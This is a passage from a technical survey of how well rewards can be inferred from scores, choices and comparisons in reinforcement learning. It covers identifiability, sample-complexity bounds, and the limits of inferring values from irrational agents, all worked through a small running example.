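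Skalse and colleagues studied how far unlimited data of various kinds would determine the reward. They prove that the exact returns of all possible complete trajectories determine it up to potential shaping that is zero at every starting state. Rewards for transitions the agent can never reach also remain undetermined, because no trajectory includes them.

Their theorems concern episodes that never end, with a discount factor below 1. Discounting shrinks potentials in the distant future almost to zero, so they drop out of the total, much as the zero potential at the end of a short episode does. The running example is finite and undiscounted, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it, but the direct count above gives the matching result.

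Noisy choices determine less about the reward. Under the softmax rule, an action's probability depends only on the differences between its Q-value and those of the other actions in the same state. Potential shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change the agent's behavior, even if the starting state has a nonzero potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy choices determine the reward except for any potential shaping and one other kind of change, S'-redistribution, where S' denotes the next state.

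When the reward for an action can depend on the next state, S'-redistribution changes those rewards but preserves their average, weighted by the probability of each next state. Suppose a third action at A led to B or C with equal probability and earned 1 either way. Rewards of 101 for reaching B and −99 for reaching C would have the same average. An agent that maximises its expected return would treat the two versions alike, so its choices couldn't distinguish them, but exact scores could, because trajectories that reached B by this action would score 100 more under the second version.

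The running example does not allow S'-redistribution, because each action leads to a single state and the rewards depend only on the state and action. Noisy choices therefore leave three free numbers, Φ(A), Φ(B) and Φ(C), while exact scores leave two. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the corresponding result for finite, undiscounted episodes, so it applies directly to the example.

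Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a problem with n states and k actions in each state has n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In the example, six rewards minus three independent probabilities leaves three free numbers. Cao and colleagues also prove that an observer can assign any value to each state and still find exactly one reward that explains the behaviour.

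Economists remove this freedom by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state. Kang calls this a normalization because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of this freedom. If every step in the example earned 1 more, every return would rise by 2 and the agent would behave the same way. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that such shifts are harmless only when the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose one route has three roads with a reward of −2 each and another has five roads with −1 each. The totals are −6 and −5, so the five-road route is better. Subtracting 1 from every road's reward changes the totals to −9 and −10, which makes the three-road route better.

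### Why optimal behaviour determines far less

An agent that always acts optimally reveals which action is best in each state but not by how much. In the example, its full policy is R at A and x at both B and C. That policy gives three inequalities instead of three equations, so all six rewards can vary within limits.

Skalse and colleagues describe how to construct the possible rewards. Each state can take any new value. The reward for each optimal action, plus the discounted value of the next state, must then equal the current state's value. Every other action can have any reward that makes this total smaller than the current state's value. For example, if the values are 10 at A, 7 at B and 3 at C, the reward must be 7 for R, 7 for x at B and 3 for x at C. It can be anything below 3 for L, below 7 for y at B and below 3 for y at C.

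Some of these rewards are dangerous for an agent that doesn't quite reach the optimum. If L and y at B get 0 and y at C gets 2.9, the four totals are:

| Trajectory | True return | Return under the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| R, then x | 4 | 10 |
| L, then x | 3 | 7 |
| L, then y | 1 | 0 |
| R, then y | 0 | 9.9 |

The best trajectory still ranks first, but the one that was worst now ranks second, only 0.1 behind. Skalse and colleagues note that practical training algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

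The recipe also assumes that the agent sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward mentioned earlier would fit too. If the record contains only trajectories, not the full policy, an observer can't learn which action the optimal agent would choose at B, because it never goes there. The rewards at B can then take any values that don't make going L worthwhile.

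### Comparing parts of trajectories

People can often say which of two trajectories is better without scoring either. A common model of their judgements uses the softmax rule again, so mistakes are more likely when the returns are close. The difference between the two returns can then be calculated from how often people give each answer. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, except on unreachable transitions, where the reward is again free. In the running example, this leaves the same three numbers free as noisy choices do.

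Comparisons of trajectory fragments are much more informative. If people compare L alone with R alone, they should prefer L 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Comparing other single steps gives all six rewards up to a common constant. One comparison between fragments of different lengths then determines the constant. For example, L alone has a reward of 1 and R followed by x has a total reward of 4, a difference of 3. If every reward were c higher, the difference would be 3 + c, because the second fragment has one more step.

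Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every possible transition. This is difficult to apply in practice because people must judge a fragment only by the rewards it contains. Someone who prefers R because it leads to C is also judging what comes next, and such judgements would make the rewards ambiguous again.

If people always preferred the trajectory with the higher return, their answers would reveal only the order of the returns, so perfect judges would be less informative than noisy ones. True returns of 4, 3, 1 and 0 would fit the answers no better than 100, 3, 1 and 0. The difference would affect an agent choosing between a guaranteed return of 3 and an even chance of the best or worst result, because the gamble is worth 2 on average with the true returns but 50 with the others. Asking people to compare gambles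 would solve this problem, leaving only the scale of the returns and an added constant undetermined. The apparent advantage of noise also depends on people's mistakes following the softmax rule exactly.

### Watching the same agent in another environment

Noisy choices mix the reward for a step with the value of the state it leads to. A second environment can separate them if the agent keeps the same rewards but its actions have different consequences. Suppose L now leads to C and R leads to B. The agent with the true rewards would choose R only 5% of the time, compared with 71% before:

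| Environment | Difference in Q-values, R minus L |
|---|---|
| Original | −1 + 1.89 = 0.89 |
| Destinations swapped | −1 − 1.89 = −2.89 |

C's value exceeds B's by 1.89. This gap favours R in the original environment and L after the swap, so it cancels when we average the two differences. The average is −1, which is correct because R earns 1 less than L.

Changing the discount factor can also help tell reward functions apart, because it changes the weight of later rewards. With no discounting, an agent would choose R 71% of the time under either the true rewards or RUDDER's. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would choose R 49% of the time under the true rewards and 61% under RUDDER's.

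Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two cases differ enough that no change to the states' values, other than adding constants, would explain the behaviour in both. The running example is too short to meet this condition fully. Even with both environments, an observer could add one constant to the rewards for L and R and another to all four second-step rewards without affecting any choice, because every episode has one first step and one second step.

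Environments that differ only slightly may satisfy the condition on paper but give unreliable estimates. With discount factors of 1 and 0.95, misjudging how often the second agent chooses R by one percentage point would change the estimate of how much more L is worth than R by about 1. The estimated difference could then be zero or twice its true value. How many trajectories are needed for a reliable estimate is a separate question, but choosing very different environments makes a reliable estimate easier to get.

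*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a recovered reward still works after the environment changes. The guarantee covers any change in the transitions if the reward is recovered from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, but only small changes if there is just one expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a way to choose the environments. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. In experiments, it needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward.

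Data from one environment are sometimes enough to determine the reward up to a constant. If an agent returns to the same states at different distances from a fixed deadline, changes in its behaviour can help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes are sufficient. The conditions hold, for example, if the environment has no randomness, the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state from there, and the deadline is far enough away. The observer must also know the reward at the deadline. In the running example, this comparison isn't possible at A because the agent visits A only once, always with two steps left.

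### Combining different kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. For example, Q-values rule out potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, while exact returns rule out S'-redistribution but not all potential shaping.

However, many combinations add nothing. In the running example, every shift that preserves the four scores also preserves the agent's noisy choices, so someone who already has the scores would learn nothing more about the step rewards from watching the agent in the same environment, however long they watched. Behaviour or scores from the swapped environment would help, because they depend on the rewards differently.

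The table counts the free numbers that unlimited data would leave in the example:

| Data | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Optimal choices in every state | 6, within limits |
| Noisy choices | 3 |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | 3 |
| Exact scores | 2 |
| Exact scores and noisy choices | 2 |
| Noisy choices in both environments | 2 |
| Exact scores in both environments | 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | 0 |

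Counting the free numbers isn't enough to tell which data are best for a given purpose. Exact scores and noisy choices in both environments each leave two free numbers, but only the noisy choices reveal the difference between L and R.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Finding the best policy in the original environment rarely requires the true step rewards. Potential shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that exact scores, noisy choices and optimal behaviour each provide enough information to find an optimal policy there. Noiseless comparisons are the main exception, because of the problem with gambles.

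This is why designers can use shaping to speed up training even when they aren't sure which states are good. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that interprets images and text to help estimate how close each state is to the goal. A bad estimate may slow training, but it doesn't change which policy is best, even if the estimates are updated along the way.

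*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that see only part of the state and must remember what happened earlier. If redistributing rewards leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, the optimal policies stay the same.

### When the environment changes

A reward that works perfectly in one environment can fail in another. Take the true rewards in the running example and set Φ(C) to 2. R now gets 2, x at C gets 2 and y at C gets −2, while the other rewards stay the same. All four original scores still match. But after the destinations are swapped, the shaped rewards lead to the wrong choice:

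| Trajectory after the swap | True return | Return under the shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| L, then x at C | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| R, then x at B | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

An agent trained on the shaped rewards would choose R and earn 2 instead of 5. The extra 2 for R made up for lower rewards at C, but R no longer leads to C. An agent trained on the ridge or RUDDER rewards would still choose L in this case, though the original scores did not guarantee this.

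Recording rewards by state, action and next state would prevent this particular mistake. The extra 2 would then belong to the transition into C and would cancel out no matter which action led there. But the original record contains no case of L leading to C, so the reward for that transition could be anything.

The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this problem to rewards that can depend on the next state and to any data that leave S'-redistribution undetermined, including both noisy and optimal behaviour. Suppose we assign any number we like to each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. Some reward then fits the old data perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment.

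In the earlier gamble, the rewards of 101 for reaching B and −99 for reaching C average 1 when both are equally likely. If the probability of reaching B rises to 60%, the average becomes 21, and if it falls to 40%, the average becomes −19. The ordinary version, with a reward of 1 either way, still averages 1. Larger rewards of opposite sign would produce any other average. The proof uses two equations, one for the average in each environment, which always have a solution when the probabilities differ.

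*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that such data can't guarantee the right optimal policies after any change in the transition probabilities. It also proves that when data leave potential shaping undetermined, they can't guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, because the potentials no longer cancel. Although the data alone can't guarantee transfer in these cases, a learned reward may still transfer well if its form suits the new environment, as many of TRIRL's rewards did in the experiments described earlier.

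If rewards can depend only on the state and action, S'-redistribution is no longer possible and the transfer theorem no longer applies. Potential shaping can still cause the same problem, as the example with swapped destinations shows. The restriction is also an assumption about the task, and it would be wrong for someone who cares whether a gamble ends in B or C.

### Reading a step reward as what mattered

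The same ambiguity affects explanations of past behaviour, even if the environment stays the same. With exact scores, L's reward minus R's is 1 + Φ(B) − Φ(C), which can be any number. An explanation that L and R contributed equally would therefore reflect the method's choice of potentials rather than what happened in the task.

Some comparisons are reliable, such as the gap between x and y within each state and the totals for complete trajectories. But the data don't show whether x was worth more at C than at B. The true rewards for x are 4 at C and 2 at B, but setting Φ(C) to 3 and leaving Φ(B) at zero would make them 1 at C and 2 at B.

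*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit in robot demonstrations. Its method can rank the actions available in one state, but comparisons between states are ambiguous because each state's values include an unknown constant. The ranking within a state is based on Q-values, which include later rewards, so it may differ from a ranking by immediate reward. At A, for example, the method would rank R above L because R leads to the better state, although L has the higher immediate reward.

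## How many trajectories are needed

Collecting more trajectories reduces random error but does not remove the ambiguities described in the previous section. How fast the error shrinks depends mainly on how the score combines the steps and on how well the trajectories cover the behaviour of interest.

### A confidence bound for least squares

Efroni and colleagues prove a limit on the error of their ridge regression. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and k the number of trajectories so far. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1. If r is the true reward and r̂ the fitted one, then with probability at least 1 − δ/10, for every k at once,

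√[sum over trajectories of (dᵢ·r̂ − dᵢ·r)² + λ × (sum of squared step-reward errors)] ≤ ℓ

ℓ = √[¼ × SAH × ln(10(1 + kH²/λ)/δ)] + √(λSA)

As before, dᵢ is the row of counts for trajectory i, and λ is the ridge penalty. The left side is mostly a sum of the errors in the totals of k recorded trajectories. Since ℓ barely grows as k increases, the typical error in a total falls roughly as 1/√k.

For a policy with expected counts d, the error in its predicted value is at most ℓ × w, where

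w = √[dᵀ(DᵀD + λI)⁻¹d]

If a policy always produces the same trajectory and the record contains that trajectory n times, w is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 recordings and 0.05 after 400. But in the running example, the scores don't determine L's reward, so w for L alone never falls below 0.41 with λ = 2, the setting Efroni and colleagues would use for two steps.

The guarantee is also loose. For a problem the size of the running example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and 100 recordings of each trajectory, the formula allows an error of about 0.9 at 99% confidence, in a total that can't exceed 2. Averaging the 100 scores of one trajectory would give a standard error of at most 0.07. Such bounds are more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for choosing a sample size.

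### Regret while learning

When an agent learns as it acts, its loss in each episode is the best possible expected return minus the expected return of the policy it used. Its regret over K episodes is the sum of these losses. If regret grows as √K, the average loss per episode falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

When the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states) are known, Efroni and colleagues obtain regret of order SAH√K. Their algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic value, which is the policy's predicted value plus ℓ × w. It therefore tries policies that might be good but whose values are still uncertain. Finding the policy with the highest optimistic value is computationally hard in general.

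A practical alternative, Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the fitted rewards, with more noise where past trajectories are less informative. The agent then follows the best policy for these noisy rewards. Ordinary planning methods can find that policy, but the regret bound is larger. The bound grows further if the agent must also learn the dynamics, in which case the algorithm adds a bonus for rarely tried actions.

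The table compares the bounds for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows when the average loss per episode would fall to 1, out of a maximum return of 20.

| Feedback and algorithm | Order of regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step, best possible | H√(SAK) | 16,000 |
| Total only, known dynamics, optimistic | SAH√K | 640,000 |
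| Total only, known dynamics, Thompson sampling | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 25.6 million |
| Total only, unknown dynamics, Thompson sampling | S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | 5.1 billion |

Much of this gap comes from the algorithms and their analysis rather than from the missing rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, reduced the regret to order √(SAH³K), which is nearly the best possible once K is large enough. In this example, that formula gives 320,000 episodes, although the guarantee may not hold for so few episodes.

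*Near-Optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the step rewards can change from one episode to the next. With known dynamics, its regret bound is H²√(SAK), which is the best possible order and corresponds to 6.4 million episodes here. With unknown dynamics, the bound is H³S√(AK).

### Predicting policy values from a fixed record

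Someone with an archive of old trajectories can't choose what to try next, so the error depends on how well the archive covers the state-action pairs a policy reaches. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs and steps, of the probability that the policy reaches the pair at that step to the probability that the recording agent did. A larger C means worse coverage.

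If the recording agent in the running example tossed a coin for every choice, the policy that chooses R and then x has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 for R and 1/0.25 = 4 for x after R, so C is 4. In the earlier skewed record, where the agent picked x only 10% of the time after R, C is 20.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie fit step rewards by least squares to n independent trajectories, with total scores between 0 and 1. They choose from M candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy,

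|predicted value − true value| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n)

To keep the error below ε, n must therefore grow in proportion to H³ × C × ln(M/δ) / ε². If C and M stay the same, doubling the episode length H means the same guarantee needs eight times as many trajectories, but coverage often worsens in longer episodes. The skewed record would need five times as many trajectories as the even one.

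The theorem bounds errors in policy values, not in individual step rewards. In the running example, the ridge rewards (with a vanishing penalty) and RUDDER's rewards both predict the value of every policy exactly, even though they are wrong about L and R. The guarantee also covers only policies in the original environment.

Choosing a policy with the fitted rewards is more demanding than evaluating one policy. The search may settle on a policy that looks good only because the record contains little data on it, so C has to be small for every policy considered. Jia and colleagues show that good coverage of the best policy alone is enough for a pessimistic method, which fits a separate reward model for each policy and favors policies that still look good under cautious estimates.

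### Why coverage of single steps is enough

Earlier analyses often compared the probabilities of whole trajectories, which can be far more demanding than comparing those of state-action pairs. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with one state and two actions, and the recording agent picks each action by coin toss. A policy that always takes the first action is twice as likely as the recording agent to take it at each step, so the ratio for each state-action pair it visits is 2. The ratio for its whole trajectory is 1,048,576, because the recording agent had only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of producing that trajectory in any episode.

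Whole trajectories seemed necessary because a small error in the total reward can hide large errors in individual steps that cancel out. A fitted reward might be 1 too high early in an episode and 1 too low later. A new policy could combine the early part of one recorded trajectory with the late part of another, and the errors might then add up.

The Markov property limits how often this can happen. Consider all the recorded trajectories that pass through some state s. Let X be the total error before s and Y the total error from s onwards. Given s, what happened earlier is independent of what happens later, so

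average of (X + Y)² ≥ variance of X + variance of Y

If the errors in the totals are small, the error before s must be close to some constant, and the error after s must be close to minus that constant. The two errors therefore also nearly cancel for a new policy that passes through s by other well-covered steps.

In the running example, the ridge rewards are 1/3 too high for L and 1/3 too low for both x and y at B, so the errors cancel whatever the agent does at B. The constants are the potentials from the previous section.

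States where X or Y varies a lot must be rare in the record, and the new policy can reach them at most C times as often. Adding up this risk over the steps gives a factor that grows as a power of H instead of exponentially. The resulting lemma bounds the average squared error in a total under the new policy by about H³ × C times the error in the record.

The result gives little reassurance about language models, because their state is normally the whole text so far. Each state therefore has only one possible past, which makes state-action coverage essentially the same as trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

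### The cost of having only a total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that their pessimistic method can find a policy within ε of optimal using on the order of H⁴ × C / ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and C measures coverage of the best policy. Each step's reward is at most 1, so a trajectory's total can reach H. They also prove that no method can improve the dependence on H and ε.

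Doubling H therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories to keep the same error in reward, but only 4 times as many to keep the same error as a share of the maximum total. The factor of 4 is lower than the factor of 8 above partly because Jia and colleagues allow one step to earn the entire score, while here no step can earn more than 1/H of the maximum.

With rewards at every step, the corresponding lower bound is of order H³/ε². Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing all the rewards into one number. Their hardest case supports this because almost nothing else in it makes learning difficult. It has just one state at each step, two actions, no randomness in the transitions and a C of at most 2.

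Comparisons between trajectories can replace numerical scores, but they are inefficient when returns differ widely. If returns range from 0 to V, Jia and colleagues' error bound for comparisons contains the factor V × exp(2V), which grows about 1,600 times larger as V rises from 1 to 4. As with choices between actions, when one option is almost always preferred, comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

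### When the learner chooses its own episodes

An active learner can improve poor coverage by exploring. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace C with coverability, the best coverage that any single set of data could provide for all the policies under consideration. With scores between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in about

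coverability × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, where d measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. The environment can have infinitely many states, and the rewards needn't be linear in any features.

The algorithm has to estimate rewards and values together, rather than fit a reward model to the scores first and then explore using that model. Chen and colleagues show that the two-step approach can leave the learner stuck in a region where new episodes never correct the model's mistakes, so in the worst case no number of episodes is enough.

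They also describe a task with known dynamics which shows that total rewards may not be enough even when episodes have only two steps. The reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes, but with only the total, any algorithm needs a number exponential in d. This is consistent with their positive result because the task's coverability must also be exponentially large.

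### Scores that require every step to succeed

Good coverage doesn't help much if the score reveals little about individual steps. Consider a lock with 20 switches that opens only if all are in the right position. A recording agent sets each switch at random and scores 1 if the lock opens. C is only 2, but the lock opens once in about a million attempts, and each failure rules out just one combination. If the score were the number of correct switches, the combination could be found in 21 attempts, one with any setting and then one with each switch flipped in turn.

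Ren and Xie prove that this kind of all-or-nothing score can require exponentially many trajectories. With n trajectories, the expected loss in the worst case is at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

Bringing the expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 trajectories when each has 20 steps, and more than 268 million when each has 30. The proof uses deterministic transitions and a coverage coefficient C of at most 2, so neither random transitions nor poor coverage explains why so many are needed.

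This is a worst case, and a more competent recording agent can make the problem far easier. An attempt can distinguish the true combination from one that differs in a single switch only if it sets the other 19 switches correctly. A random attempt has a 1 in 524,288 chance of doing so, but an agent that sets each switch correctly 95% of the time has a 38% chance. Records with a reasonable share of successes are therefore much more useful than records in which almost every attempt fails.

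Ren and Xie also give conditions under which scores other than sums remain manageable. One condition uses a coefficient that compares how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ with how much their predicted scores differ. If very different step rewards can produce nearly the same scores, the coefficient is large and the guarantee is weak. A second coefficient measures how well these differences are preserved when the algorithm works backwards through the episode.

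These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. For the sums in the running example, the first coefficient is infinite because different step rewards produce identical scores, yet those scores are enough to find the best policy. The separate theorem for sums avoids this problem because it doesn't require the step rewards to be recoverable.

### The critical horizon

Emadi studies how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether an early step was done well. Suppose a product is either good or defective, and each later stage has a 5% chance of switching its status. A product that is good 20 stages before the end has a 56% chance of finishing good, compared with 44% for a defective one. With 50 stages left, the chances are 50.3% and 49.7%.

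Emadi measures how easy it is to tell two cases apart with the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when their probabilities are identical. Let Δ² be its value just after the step in question, and η the largest share of it that can survive each later stage. In the example, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. If ε is the acceptable probability of error, adding together both kinds of mistake, then the number of outcomes must be at least

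(1 − ε)² / (η^(stages left) × Δ²)

With Δ² = 1 and a small ε, that is about 70 outcomes with 20 stages left, 38,000 with 50 and 1.4 billion with 100. Solving for the number of stages gives the critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which n outcomes could be enough:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 109 steps if η is 0.9 but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than 7 steps to the 109-step horizon. Sampling several continuations from the same point has limited benefit because their outcomes tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations is equivalent to at most 10 independent ones.

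Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage in this setting worsens exponentially with trajectory length. The two results also concern different problems. If a defect 50 stages before the end changes the chance of success by only half a percentage point, failing to detect it hardly affects a policy's value, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which stage caused the defect.

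The proof also considers only tests that use the final outcomes. If the record shows whether the product was good after each stage, estimating the 5% switching rate at each stage and combining the estimates takes far less data. The limit is therefore most convincing when nobody can observe whether each stage left things good or bad, as in a chain of reasoning where the text doesn't reveal whether it is correct.

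### Adding scores partway through

With an intermediate check, earlier steps need to be traced only as far as the check, so the count of stages restarts there. Emadi gives the example of a semiconductor process with 50 stages. With 10,000 test wafers, an η of 0.85 and a Δ² of 0.2, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the process needs at least one intermediate check. Evenly spaced checks are best if every stage loses information at the same rate.

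Whether scoring more segments of each episode speeds up learning depends on the type of score. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* finds that using more segments hardly reduces regret when each score is the sum of the segment's rewards. When each segment gets a yes-or-no result instead, the regret bounds contain the factor exp(H × r_max / (2m)), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r_max the largest step reward and m the number of segments. For 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, this factor is about 22,000 for one segment, 148 for two and 12 for four.

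Regret measures only how well the agent performs, so extra sums can still help explain a score. In the running example, a score after the first step would help in this way.

### Rates for inverse reinforcement learning

Without scores, the data are the demonstrator's choices, and the difference between two options is hardest to estimate when the demonstrator almost always picks the same one. In the running example, the estimated difference between x and y has a standard error of about 0.3 after 100 visits to B and about 0.75 after 100 visits to C, where the choices are more lopsided.

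Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight errors by how much they affect behaviour, so an error of 0.75 at C counts about as much as one of 0.3 at B. With this weighting, the squared error in the reward falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. So does the excess mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the model's, measured by KL divergence. Reducing that mismatch tenfold therefore takes 10 times as many demonstrations. Earlier bounds of order 1/√n on a similar measure implied 100 times as many.

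Their theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can compute the best noisy policy for any candidate reward. It also requires that no two sets of weights predict the same behaviour. The running example meets this requirement only if the observer fixes the reward for one action in each state, as economists do. When the transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights.

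*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) allows much more flexible rewards but uses one long sequence of N steps instead of separate trajectories. It assumes softmax choices with a known noise setting and discount factor, and a process whose state soon depends little on where it started. The longer this takes, the fewer independent observations the N steps are worth.

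Their main rate also depends on the number of dimensions in the state, p, and on how smoothly the Q-values vary with it, measured by b. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as

(1/N)^(2b/(2b + p))

They prove a lower bound with the same exponent. With b = 2, which roughly means that the Q-values have no sudden changes in slope, a tenfold reduction in squared error requires the following increases in data:

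| Reward model | Increase in data |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of weights, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | 10 times |
| Smooth Q-values, 2 state dimensions | 32 times |
| Smooth Q-values, 10 state dimensions | 3,200 times |
| Smooth Q-values, 17 state dimensions, as in HalfCheetah | 178,000 times |

This rate applies to an ideal calculation that uses the exact transition probabilities. A version that uses only the observed steps has additional errors. Of all the rewards that explain the behaviour, Belomestny and colleagues choose by convention the one with the smallest average square. The estimates from both versions approach this reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

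Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee still holds if no reward in the model explains the expert exactly. In that case, more demonstrations bring the estimate closer to the reward in the model whose predicted behaviour best matches the expert's, even if the expert was not following any fixed reward.

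## Whether one fixed set of values explains past behaviour

Methods for unscored behaviour assume a model of how the person or animal behaves, and they usually assume that one fixed reward explains the whole record. Both assumptions are unreliable because people and animals misjudge risks, give in to temptation and change their minds. A method that ignores this will count the effects of those mistakes and changes as part of the reward. Behaviour alone doesn't show how much of it comes from values and how much from error.

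### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean the process that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. The planner and reward together produce the behaviour, and an observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

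Even if an observer already knows what an agent would do in every state, so that more data can't help, every possible reward fits the agent's behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for any reward there is a planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions anyway.

Suppose the agent in the running example would choose R at A and x at both B and C. All these pairs fit:

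| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: seeks the highest return | The true rewards |
| Anti-rational: seeks the lowest return | The true rewards with every sign reversed |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for R and for x in both states, 0 for the rest |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for R and for x in both states, 0 for the rest |
| Indifferent: takes these actions whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

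The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Under the true rewards, the best trajectory is R then x. With the signs reversed, the best trajectory is R then y, which is the worst under the true rewards.

A second environment can resolve some of the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it can't separate the rational pair from the anti-rational one, because reversing the planner cancels the reversal of the reward in every environment. For example, if L led to C and R led to B, both pairs would predict L followed by x.

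Rawat and Rust give a noisy counterpart of the greedy pair, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. In the running example, R gets −0.34, L gets −1.23, and x and y at B get −0.13 and −2.13. These rewards reproduce the agent's noisy choices exactly. They also make the value of every state zero, so an agent that plans ahead would behave the same as one that never does.

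### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
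2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent pair. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes very little code, so the opposite of the right pair is about as simple as the right pair.
4. A pair that people would accept as reasonable has to specify exactly how biased the agent is in each situation, which takes more code.

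The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an opposing argument. The behaviour doesn't determine which of these judgements to use, so the pair has to specify that too.

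The third step creates a serious problem even without the fourth. If a person's values and their exact opposites are about equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

Complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the right pair of planner and reward is a single symbol, but they would need to know the right pair first. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help much either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in others.

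### Assumptions about how people behave

People can still judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would infer that the student misjudged the time. An observer who assumed that the student overvalued immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoyed the late nights.

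One natural assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the anti-rational planner, which always does as badly as it can. Kim and colleagues use a more precise version of the assumption, which puts an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. But the assumption doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because a greedy agent with that reward gets the most reward possible.

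To exclude the greedy pair, the observer can also assume that rewards stay the same when the environment changes. If L led to C and R led to B, the greedy agent would still choose R, while the rational agent would switch to L. Data from the new environment would then distinguish the two agents, but only because the observer had ruled out a new reward for that environment.

### Evidence from inside the agent

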